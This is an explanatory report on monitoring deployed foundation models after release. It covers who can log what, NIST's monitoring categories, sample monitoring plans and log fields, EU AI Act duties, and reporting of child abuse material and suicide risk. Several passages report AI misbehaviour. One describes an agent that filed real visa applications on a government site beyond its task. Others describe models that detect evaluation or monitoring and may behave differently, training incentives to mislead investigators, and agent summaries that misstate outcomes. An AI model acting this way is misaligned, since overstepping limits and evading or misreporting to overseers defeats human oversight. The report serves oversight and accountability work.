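# Monitoring and Mandated Reporting for Deployed Foundation Models

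## What happens after release, and who can see it

A foundation model is an AI model that an organisation trains on broad data so that many different products can build on it. Large language models, which produce text, are the most familiar kind. Multimodal models also handle images, sound or video. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and a deployer is one that builds it into a product or uses it in its own work. OpenAI is both, because it trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the chatbot. Regulators are public bodies with legal powers over some part of developing or using these models, such as a medicines agency, a data protection authority or a dedicated AI office.

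Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, its use or its effects after the system has gone into operation. Other industries do this routinely. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration follows the effects of medicines across the population, and calls for something similar for AI. But unlike a tablet, which stays the same from the factory to the patient, a foundation model's answer passes through several organisations on its way to a reader, and each of them can change it and keeps its own records.

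### One request, there and back

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a phone app with a chatbot that accepts photographs. A customer photographs a box of cold medicine and asks whether it is safe to take with the painkillers they have at home.

The customer is the user, and knows things that no log contains, including the dose of the painkiller, the reason for asking and, later, what happened. The pharmacy is the deployer, and its servers can store the photograph, the question, the customer's account and the time. Before sending anything on, the app adds instructions that the customer never sees (for example, to recommend a pharmacist in doubtful cases) and perhaps a page from the pharmacy's drug database. If that page is out of date, the pharmacy is best placed to find out.

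The bundle then goes to a host, the company that runs the model on its computers and accepts requests over the internet. The host is often the developer, but sometimes it is a cloud company. For example, Microsoft hosted Mistral Large, a model that the French company Mistral developed, on its Azure servers (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). The host can log which business customer sent the request, which version of the model answered, and whether an automatic filter flagged anything. It also receives the photograph and the question, but users and deployers often expect it to leave the content alone, and it may only process the content anonymously for safety or commercial purposes.

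A developer that does not host its model knows how it trained and tested the model, but may learn nothing about the requests people send it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites earlier research which found that developers do not know how people use their models unless deployers monitor use and pass the information back.

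As the reply returns to the customer, the host can record what the model produced. The pharmacy's app may shorten or block that text before displaying it, so only the pharmacy's log can show what the customer read. Most of what follows happens offline. If the customer falls ill, a doctor may treat the illness without hearing about the chatbot. If the medicine was for the customer's child, the person harmed never had an account. Stein and Dunlop include such people in the chain as a separate group, "affected people". The regulator has no record of the exchange at this point, and learns of it only if someone complains, if it asks, or if the law requires one of the companies to report it.

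Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private hardware, in which case no outside host can keep a log.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers now commonly test models before release. Rao and colleagues call these tests valuable but list reasons why the results carry over imperfectly to real use. The first is that a model can give different answers to the same input, so a good answer in a test doesn't guarantee a good one later. Rare failures are especially hard to catch. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of showing no dangerous answers. After release, at a million conversations a day, the chatbot would give about ten dangerous answers daily.

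People also find uses that nobody tested. The pharmacy may have checked the chatbot on medicine boxes, and customers may then send it photographs of rashes. Stein and Dunlop add that a system's performance can change when someone connects it to a web browser or a calculator, and that nobody can foresee all the consequences of two AI systems interacting. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators may underestimate what a model can do because they allow it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a test can also change its results.

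Whittlestone and Clark (2021) write in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that AI systems "are not static products", because developers keep updating them after release with new data, some of it from users. If the pharmacy revises its hidden instructions in April and the host switches to a newer model in June, a test from March no longer describes the product in use.

Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, which Rao and colleagues say raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Monitoring does not fully solve this problem, since the same report includes warnings that a model might also change its behaviour when it detects monitoring. Still, records of real use capture the behaviour that affects people, even if the model behaves differently in tests.

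There is now also a theoretical security argument for moving to continuous monitoring and updating. NIST (2026) supports this move with a mathematical proof that extends the logic behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

### Three kinds of information, and why to link them

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop sort what can be known after release into three kinds.

- **Model integration and use** covers which products contain a model, in which industries and regions, and how heavily they use it. Hosts usually hold this. An example is the volume of requests broken down by industry code.
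- **Application use** covers what people do with a particular product: the purpose of their requests, how far the product relies on outside tools, or anonymised conversations that users have agreed to share. Application developers usually hold this.
- **Incidents and impacts** covers harms, near misses and wider effects on society. Some of it sits in company records, such as counts of refused requests and closed accounts, but much of it comes from observing or surveying the people affected.

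Stein and colleagues use recruitment as an example of harm that can go unseen. Employers screen CVs with language models, which may discriminate against applicants because of their names, and if many employers rely on a few systems, the same bias can recur across all of them. If three rejected applicants complain about three different employers, each complaint on its own looks like a local dispute. An investigator could then learn from application records that all three employers let software rank the CVs and read only the top of the list, and from integration records that the three programs, sold under different brands, run on the same model. The complaints would then have a possible common cause, and the investigator would know which other employers to check.

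The integration records also help investigators avoid jumping to that conclusion. If 80% of all recruitment software uses the model, three unrelated complaints would all involve it about half the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). If only 10% uses it, that would happen about once in a thousand times. Because the complaints are identical in both cases, investigators need to know who uses the model to judge how seriously to take the coincidence. Even then, they need a proper comparison of applicants to establish discrimination.

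Stein and colleagues use "interconnected" monitoring to mean both this kind of linking and tying what it reveals to a specific remedy. Their position paper reports no trial of a linked system for AI, and its evidence from other fields is encouraging but patchy. Incident reporting in hospitals works best alongside standard corrective actions, and accident investigation boards have sharply cut transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues use the same three kinds of information and list linking them systematically as an open problem. They also find that developers disclose little usage data beyond high-level statistics.

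### NIST's six categories of monitoring

In March 2026, Rao and colleagues published NIST AI 800-4 for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It divides what to look for in this information into six categories. The questions below follow those categories, and the examples apply them to the pharmacy's chatbot.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Pharmacists check a weekly sample of photographs and count the labels that the chatbot misread |
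| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How often photograph uploads fail |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers realise that no pharmacist wrote the answer |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to hide instructions to the model inside a photograph |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Whether the app deletes photographs when its privacy terms say it will |
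| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether regular users stop consulting pharmacists about serious symptoms |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. If a model misreads a label and a customer trusts the misreading, for example, the incident involves both functionality and human factors.

The team began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories. It then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited outside experts, and one with 157 participants. About 200 of the people involved came from outside government. Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme from notes. The reading list grew to 87 papers. The number six deserves less weight than the categories, because while drafting, the team gave paper abstracts to three language models and asked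 for "approximately 6 categories". The team then revised the list by hand and presented it at the workshops.

This method shows what practitioners think about, which may differ from what causes the most harm. Human factors, for example, made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security a smaller one. Rao and colleagues read the first gap as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors. The literature search stopped in June 2025, so it missed later work. The report also deliberately leaves out the spread of AI through the economy, economic trends and social indicators, so it doesn't cover much of what Stein and colleagues would ask hosts for. It treats incident monitoring only briefly. Most importantly, it catalogues difficulties, so it gives a deployer good questions to ask about a chatbot but no tested procedure for answering them.

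### Monitoring, testing, incident reports and regular reports

People often use these terms loosely, and the differences matter once a law or a contract depends on them.

In testing, someone chooses the inputs and compares the results with a standard. Monitoring follows a system in operation, usually over time. Whittlestone and Clark define it as measurement carried out as a continuing practice, and illustrate the difference with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that found commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. But a single audit doesn't measure next year's version, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests and produce a continuous stream of results. A test can therefore be part of monitoring, as when the pharmacy sends the same 200 photographs to its live chatbot every night.

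The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes incident reporting as a reactive process in which a specific event meets set criteria and triggers a one-way notification to an authority. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts users and victims, as well as companies, among those who can report.

Definitions of an incident vary. That paper's working definition is based on effects, starting with real-world harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, bases its definition of a "control incident" on the AI agent's behavior. The agent must have taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that broke its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside was affected. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent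 risk of it. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice while working within its limits, that could be an incident under the effects-based definition but not under the agencies' definition.

A regular report is due at fixed intervals, whether or not anything went wrong. If the pharmacy files no incident reports for a year, there may have been no incidents, or nobody may have looked for them. A regular report that gives the number of conversations and how many of them someone checked helps a regulator tell which.

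### Governments and monitoring since 2021

Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems, including a national record of concrete harms. Governments would examine commercially available systems and would not seek more company information than an ordinary customer could expect to get.

Later proposals went further. *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a 2023 workshop paper, argued that the US might need a new agency to investigate harms that cut across sectors and hold developers accountable for them. A year later, Stein and colleagues listed data that governments could request from companies, using legal compulsion if voluntary cooperation fell short. By then, the EU's AI Act had made some reporting mandatory. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats compulsory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents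 and hardware stockpiles as a minimum. What customers can observe from outside, which seemed sufficient in 2021, cannot reliably provide any of this information.

In the United States the most recent push came from an episode during testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and across May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. None went through, and Anthropic reported the matter itself. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for doing so. The joint practices from NIST and the security agencies appeared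 the next day. (Their "super intelligence" is simply the federal government's new term for AI, as Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, explains.)

Those practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, though deployers may use them too. The division of responsibilities for products already in public use remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants held that May. The future work it lists includes monitoring, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

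## Planning what to record

A monitoring plan sets out, before anything goes wrong, what an organisation will measure and how it will respond to the results. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to monitor and what should happen once someone found an anomaly. A plan can settle both by specifying, in order, the harm, a countable event, an indicator, a data source, the frequency of measurement, the threshold for action and the person who must act.

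### A plan for one harm

A hypothetical chatbot edits photographs that users upload, 200,000 times a day. "Misuse of images" is too vague to measure, since it covers forged receipts as well as stalking. The plan has to specify who gets hurt and how, including through uses the product was never meant for. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. In this example, the harm is that a user uploads a photograph of a real person and receives a realistic nude or sexual image that the person never agreed to.

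The event being counted needs a definition precise enough that two reviewers of the same reply reach the same count. EU law now supplies most of one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans systems intended to produce such images, and systems that foreseeably produce them without adequate safeguards. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, limit the ban to realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. This excludes cartoons, but an absurd background doesn't exempt an image, because only the person has to look realistic.

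The plan can copy these criteria and add counting rules. One reply containing four such images is one event. A refused request is an attempt and belongs in a separate column. Reviewers cannot tell from a picture whether there was consent, so they have to assume there was none unless the company has a record of it. Their count will therefore be slightly higher than it would be under the law's definition.

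A sensible indicator is the number of events per 100,000 edits delivered. The filter already counts blocked requests, but that count is a poor substitute because it rises both when more people make such requests and when the filter improves, and it falls when the filter breaks. Workshop participants warned Rao and colleagues about the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get.

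The company can collect data by running a slow, thorough classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) over edits the chatbot has already delivered, and having trained people check whatever it flags. Suppose they confirm four events on an average day, or 2 per 100,000 edits. That is a minimum, because it excludes events the classifier misses. A complaints form that doesn't require an account would catch some of the missed events, since the person in the photograph is often not a customer.

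There is no agreement on how often to measure. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" One way to decide is to work out how much harm a fault would do between checks. If a bad update raised the rate to 50 per 100,000, the chatbot would deliver 100 of these edits a day. It could deliver 700 between weekly checks, or about four between hourly checks.

The threshold has to distinguish chance variation from a real increase in the rate of events. If events occur independently and average four a day, chance alone will produce seven or more about once every nine days, and twelve or more about once every three years. A threshold of seven would therefore cause frequent false alarms, while a threshold of twelve would miss a modest increase. The plan can use both, so that someone examines the records at seven events and switches the feature off at twelve. Whatever the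 daily total, each confirmed event still calls for action against the account and help for the person depicted.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) advises developers to decide before an incident what will trigger a response and who can order it. The responses it describes range from blocking particular users, through limiting requests, features and uses, to shutting down the model. For this chatbot, the plan could name a safety manager and a weekend deputy, either of whom can disable edits to photographs of people without first asking the product team.

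### What goes in the log

Counting events takes only a few pieces of information about each request, but finding out why the count rose takes more, and that information has to be recorded when the requests are made.

| Field | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Request number, shared along the chain | Joining the app's, the host's and any outside tool's records of one exchange |
| Time, in a single time zone | Matching a rise in harm to an update, and putting events in order |
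| Model version, settings and version of the hidden instructions | Comparing results before and after a change |
| Group of servers that answered | Finding a fault that affects only part of the traffic |
| Account, under a substitute code | Telling 400 attempts by one person from single attempts by 400 people |
| Safeguards that ran, and those that triggered | Telling a filter that missed an image from a filter that never ran |
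| Tool calls and their results | Reconstructing what an agent did |
| Outcome: delivered, refused, blocked by the app, reported by a user | Counting what reached people |

The shared request number is easy to overlook. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. Without a shared number, an investigator has to guess from timestamps which records from different companies match.

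For images, the log should hold the picture that the model received, because apps often shrink uploads first, which can make details such as the text on a medicine label unreadable. If the chatbot edits a picture, the log should link the edited version to the original so that a reviewer can see what changed. A company that doesn't want to store pictures can store fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each image. A perceptual fingerprint still matches after resizing and light editing, so it can reveal that another account has uploaded the same photograph. But a reviewer can't tell from a fingerprint whether the classifier was right to flag the image. Sexual images of children need a separate legal procedure, because storing them is a crime in many countries.

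Many systems record audio only as a transcript. A transcript omits tone, background voices and vocal clues to the speaker's age, and it may contain transcription errors. Nobody can use it to check whether a model imitated a real person's voice.

For agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, actions matter more than text. When the Anthropic model filed visa applications on a real State Department website, a report of "form submitted" would have looked the same as one from the practice copy. The web address in the tool call shows which site the model used. For each tool call, the log should therefore record the tool's name, the exact input, the permissions in force, the result and whether a human approved the step.

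The record of an outcome should come from the system the agent acted on, such as the website's confirmation or the altered file, because the agent's own summary can be wrong. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They add that by early 2026 half of the agents people downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments, and that most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

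### Noticing that the service has changed

Version numbers in a log record intended changes, so they are less useful when a service gets worse by accident. This happened to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the trouble to three faults in the systems that ran the models.

On 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. A configuration error on 25 August made Thai or Chinese characters appear in some English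 replies. New code released around the same time exposed an older bug that sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests had missed the decline in answer quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Internal privacy controls also limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine many of the bad answers.

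An ordinary test is unlikely to detect a fault like this. Suppose, for illustration, that a test has 200 questions, and that healthy servers get 90% right and the wrong servers get 80% right. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score drops by 0.08 percentage points. Even at 16% it drops by only 1.6 points, and a score on 200 questions typically varies by about 2 points by chance. But if the log records which group of servers answered, and the tester sends 1,000 questions to each group, the 10-point gap is about six times the typical chance variation.

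Anthropic's main remedies were tests that better distinguish working from broken versions, and continuous quality testing on live systems. Any deployer can do a version of this with a fixed test set, like the 200 photographs that the pharmacy sends every night. The test requests should take the same route as customers' requests, and the deployer should sort the results by model version and server group where the host reveals them. The set should stay unchanged so that scores are comparable from month to month, and the deployer should use a second set to test new kinds of use.

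A deployer can send a small random share of requests to a new version and compare the results with the old version's. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first and still didn't catch the faults, so this step needs good indicators as well as a cautious schedule.

Complaints are still necessary. One of Rao and colleagues' participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, which makes complaints a poor measure of average quality. They work better for comparisons, for instance of complaints per 1,000 conversations on each version. They can also be more specific than scores. After Anthropic withdrew the faulty code from one model, user reports led it to a second, Opus 3. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), carried a notice about Opus 3 on 12 September.

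In spring 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse while the model and its servers worked normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the product: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new hidden instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but Anthropic removed it after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one test. A pharmacy could make its chatbot worse in the same way by editing one sentence, so the hidden instructions and default settings belong in the log along with the model's name.

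### Privacy and retention

The privacy controls that slowed Anthropic's engineers protect sensitive information. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and their photographs include bystanders who never consented. From a privacy standpoint, the safest choice is to keep no record, because a stored conversation can leak, turn up in a court case or be put to a use that nobody mentioned when collecting it. Removing names gives only limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could let an outsider identify its user. They also cite a study of chatbot conversations in which software for finding personal information mostly missed sensitive sexual content.

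One argument for broad logging is that nobody can search deleted records when a new harm comes to light. A developer that logs only what looks dangerous at the time will miss the dangers nobody foresaw. Deletion also protects the user at the expense of other people. For example, someone who discovers a fake nude image of themselves six months after it was made needs the record to identify the user who made it.

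The delay before a harm surfaces is a starting point for deciding how long to keep records. Anthropic began investigating roughly three weeks after the routing fault appeared. A company that had the same fault and deleted conversations after seven days would by then have lost the first two weeks of affected conversations. Since different fields carry different risks, a company could keep full conversations for 30 days, flagged ones until reviewers close the case, and technical fields such as version and server group for two years. These periods are illustrative. The company should also restrict who can open a conversation and record each time someone does.

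Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for processing personal data, and may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed number of days. Keeping data because it might be useful one day does not meet these requirements. If a company says it keeps data to investigate reports of harmful edits, and gives figures on how late those reports arrive, a data protection authority can assess its case. Stricter rules cover sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. One exception lets companies process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended this exception beyond high-risk AI systems, but it gives no general permission for safety logging.

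Under some business customers' contracts, the host keeps none of their prompts or replies. The host can still run an automatic filter while it handles a request, and can keep a count of the results if the contract allows, but its staff cannot check afterwards whether the filter was right. The customer must then do most of the monitoring, so the contract should specify which records the customer keeps. The host should also publish the share of its traffic that it cannot review, or readers will assume its figures cover all traffic.

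Keeping totals instead of individual records (aggregation) eases part of the conflict. Weekly totals by version are enough to spot a trend, and some tools group conversations by topic without showing anyone the text. But totals can't be turned back into individual records. If reviewers find that they defined an event badly, they can't recount last year's events, and they can't use totals to explain how a particular person came to harm. Small totals can also identify people, as when a village pharmacy records a single flagged question about HIV medicine on a Tuesday. Suppressing every total below ten would prevent that, but would also hide the first nine cases of a new problem.

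### When the developer sees nothing

All of this assumes that someone hosts the model and can see the requests, which isn't the case when people run an open-weight model on their own machines. The developer also can't withdraw such a model after releasing it. O'Brien and colleagues excluded these models from their framework because the restrictions it describes would be largely unenforceable. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm's activity would not appear in any developer's records.

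Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can keep the same log as any other host. Their figures leave out use on private machines, which people planning abuse have reason to prefer, so the rate of harm on hosted services probably underestimates the overall rate. Download counts show which versions are spreading, but they make a poor denominator for a rate of harm because one download may serve a million people or none, and automated systems download the same file repeatedly.

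Deployers know what they use a model for and what went wrong, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to span the whole supply chain. A deployer with no contractual or legal duty to report incidents has little incentive to do so.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated text, images or sound that lets an investigator trace a suspicious file back to a model. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found that adversarial users can easily remove watermarks from text, and someone running an open-weight model can often switch off the code that adds them. Developers can also watch public forums and known malware for signs of their models, or download popular modified versions and run the fixed test set on them to check whether the safeguards still work.

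Tanjaya and Pratt, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, list the decentralised use of open models among the main unsolved challenges and recommend research into ways of collecting information about this use. Current methods can sometimes show that an open-weight model played a part in a harm, but not how common the harm is.

### What the EU requires of a plan

The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for the most advanced general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, to monitor it under a written plan and keep that plan in the system's technical documentation. The Commission proposed dropping a standard template for the plan and has been preparing guidelines.

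It is unclear when the post-market monitoring duties start. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus was to enter into force three days after its publication on 24 July. datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026) reports that it postponed the obligations for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Yet Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists post-market monitoring duties as in force since 2 August 2026. Most likely, the monitoring article already applies but the rules defining those high-risk systems do not, which would leave it few systems to cover until December 2027.

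Obligations for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice or demonstrate compliance in another way. The part of the Code that deals with monitoring, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models with "systemic risk". Its lead drafters assumed that this would mean about 5 to 15 companies.

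Signatories commit to gathering information about what their models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have. Signatories that run their own products on a model must monitor it inside those products. All signatories must consider eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and privacy-preserving logging. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already accepted.

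Monitoring feeds into the Model Report, in which the company explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. If something materially undermines that justification, the company must update the report, and a change in how people use the model can be enough. A plan under the Code therefore needs an indicator for changes in use as well as indicators for harm. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

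The Code is fairly specific about who must act. One way to satisfy it includes having an executive who monitors risk management and has no responsibility for research or products. But the Code lets each company decide which events to count, how often to measure, and where to set most thresholds, so two signatories could both comply and still publish figures that can't be compared.

The Code sets retention periods of at least five years for documentation about serious incidents and at least ten for documentation of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards. Neither period applies to ordinary conversations. But the Omnibus added Article 75a, which lets the AI Office order operators of the AI systems it supervises to retain all data and documents needed to check their compliance (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that deletes conversations automatically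 needs a way to suspend deletion on the day such an order arrives.

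## Starting with well-understood harms

A harm is well understood when people agree on its definition, have confirmed examples of it, can check whether a detector is right, and know who should receive reports. A developer that begins with such a harm can count its detector's mistakes. If the detector flags a photograph and trained reviewers agree that it is innocent, the detector was wrong. With a vaguer harm, such as making people less independent-minded, the reviewers would disagree about what to look for before they could judge the detector.

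Starting with well-understood harms also prepares a developer to monitor less familiar ones, which require the same reviewers, logs and outside contacts. Reviewers sometimes notice a new harm while working through cases of a known one.

Three harms that developers already look for meet the conditions to different degrees.

| | Child sexual abuse material | Suicide and self-harm | Hacking and fraud |
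|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Criminal law supplies it | Clinical terms, with many borderline cases | Criminal law supplies it, but much depends on intent |
| Known examples | Millions of confirmed files | Conversations that clinicians have assessed | Past investigations |
| Checking the detector | Reviewers can check one file at a time | Reviewers can check a conversation but may disagree | Investigators may need to compare many accounts |
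| Who receives a report | One national clearing house | Nobody receives individual cases as a matter of course | No single body |

### From a flag to a referral

People cannot read every conversation on a large service, so companies narrow the conversations down in steps. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and in 100 of them someone wants help with a fraud.

1. A fast, cheap classifier scores every conversation. If it catches 90 of the 100 frauds (a sensitivity of 90%) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations (its false positive rate), it passes on about 10,090.
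2. A slower, stronger model reads the flagged conversations in full. If it keeps nine in ten of the real cases and 2% of the harmless ones, about 280 conversations remain, and 81 of them are real.
3. Trained reviewers read those 280 and decide whether the user broke the rules and how serious the case is.
4. The company warns the user, limits or suspends the account, or closes it. The user can appeal.
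5. In the most serious cases, someone with the authority to do so decides whether to tell an outside body, such as the police.

The stronger check reduces the reviewers' load by about 9,800 conversations a day, but it also misses nine real frauds, in addition to the ten that the classifier missed. Nobody will notice these losses unless reviewers also read a small random sample of the conversations each step discards.

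Appeals give some information about wrongful bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those that users contested. That rate can't be applied to all bans, because people who appeal probably differ from those who don't. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to harm, such as use from a country it doesn't serve.

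### Child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) consists of images and videos that show children in sexually explicit conduct. The US federal definition includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from images of a real child, so a reviewer doesn't need to determine how an image was made before reporting it.

The older way of detecting CSAM is image matching, which compares fingerprints of pictures, called hashes. Analysts at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, review a file at least three times before adding its hash to a list that companies can use. NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. When a user uploads a picture, the company computes its hash and looks for it on the list. A match means the picture is almost certainly one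 that analysts have already examined.

A newly generated image isn't on any list of known abuse images, so a company needs a classifier to determine from the picture itself whether the content is sexual and whether the person is a child. This is harder than matching known images, because some adults look young and many innocent family photographs show children with few clothes on. Developers also struggle to train and test such classifiers, since possessing the images is a crime.

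Anthropic uses both methods on files that people upload to its own services. It sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, including 12,614 from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar abuse, and the remaining 254 are not accounted for by the published categories. Both detectors check uploads, so their results do not measure how often a model produces such images.

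Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining actual knowledge of it. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and enticement (persuading a child into sexual activity) and raised the fines. A company with at least 100 million monthly users now risks a fine of up to $850,000 for knowingly failing to report, and up to $1 million for a repeat offence. After reporting, the company must preserve the contents of the report for a year.

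The law does not require companies to search for the material, as PolicyRisk, a legal reference site, points out. If it did, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf without a warrant. A company that never looks therefore has nothing to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 submitted a report in 2025.

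NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year across all kinds of online services. Its web page *Generative AI (GAI)* originally put the number involving generative AI at 1.5 million, up from 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC now puts it at more than 400,000, which makes the increase about sixfold rather than twenty-twofold.

Most of the difference came from Amazon, which had scanned billions of files from the public web before using them to train its models. It removed 1,098,047 files as possible CSAM and reported them all. Amazon staff later reviewed the files and confirmed 4,376. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports. Since "billions" means at least two billion, the detector had wrongly flagged fewer than one file in 1,800. That would be a respectable result for a first filter, but Amazon reported the flagged files before anyone had reviewed them. Its photo storage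 service, where people check each hash match, reported 21,437 images in the same year.

NCMEC also told the US Senate that none of the reports were useful to the police, because they contained no location or suspect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) recounts an Amazon representative's explanation that the company had intentionally designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user. Collecting less data usually protects privacy, but here it left investigators without leads from even the 4,376 genuine reports until Amazon supplied the web addresses.

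Other developers had similar trouble. More than 90% of the 135,000 reports from X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, were unusable to investigators until the company resent them with fuller user details. No law specifies what a report must contain, according to an NCMEC statement that Senate committee chair Grassley quoted in a letter. Public pressure has brought some improvements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) reports that by August 2026, after the committee's inquiry, Amazon was having people confirm each detection on the public web before reporting it, and X.AI had begun to include the prompts behind generated images where relevant.

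Most of the AI-related reports that NCMEC could classify began with an upload. In more than 145,000, a user put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt, and in another 30,000 the user added a prompt. Only about 7,000 concerned people generating or possessing AI-made images. Uploads may be more common than these other cases, or companies may detect them more often because hash matching works on them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported files as AI-made, while the companies submitting files had labelled only about 11,000 that way.

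OpenAI's own reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory, a technology news site. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. These totals can exceed the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or file and also counts supplements to earlier reports. They also don't show how fast abuse is growing, because more people use ChatGPT than in 2024 and better detection would also raise the count.

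### Suicide and self-harm

A person who mentions suicide to a chatbot may be planning it, remembering a friend, writing a novel or joking about an exam. Companies therefore have to choose how strong the signs must be before they count a conversation. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages meet a looser definition, which includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

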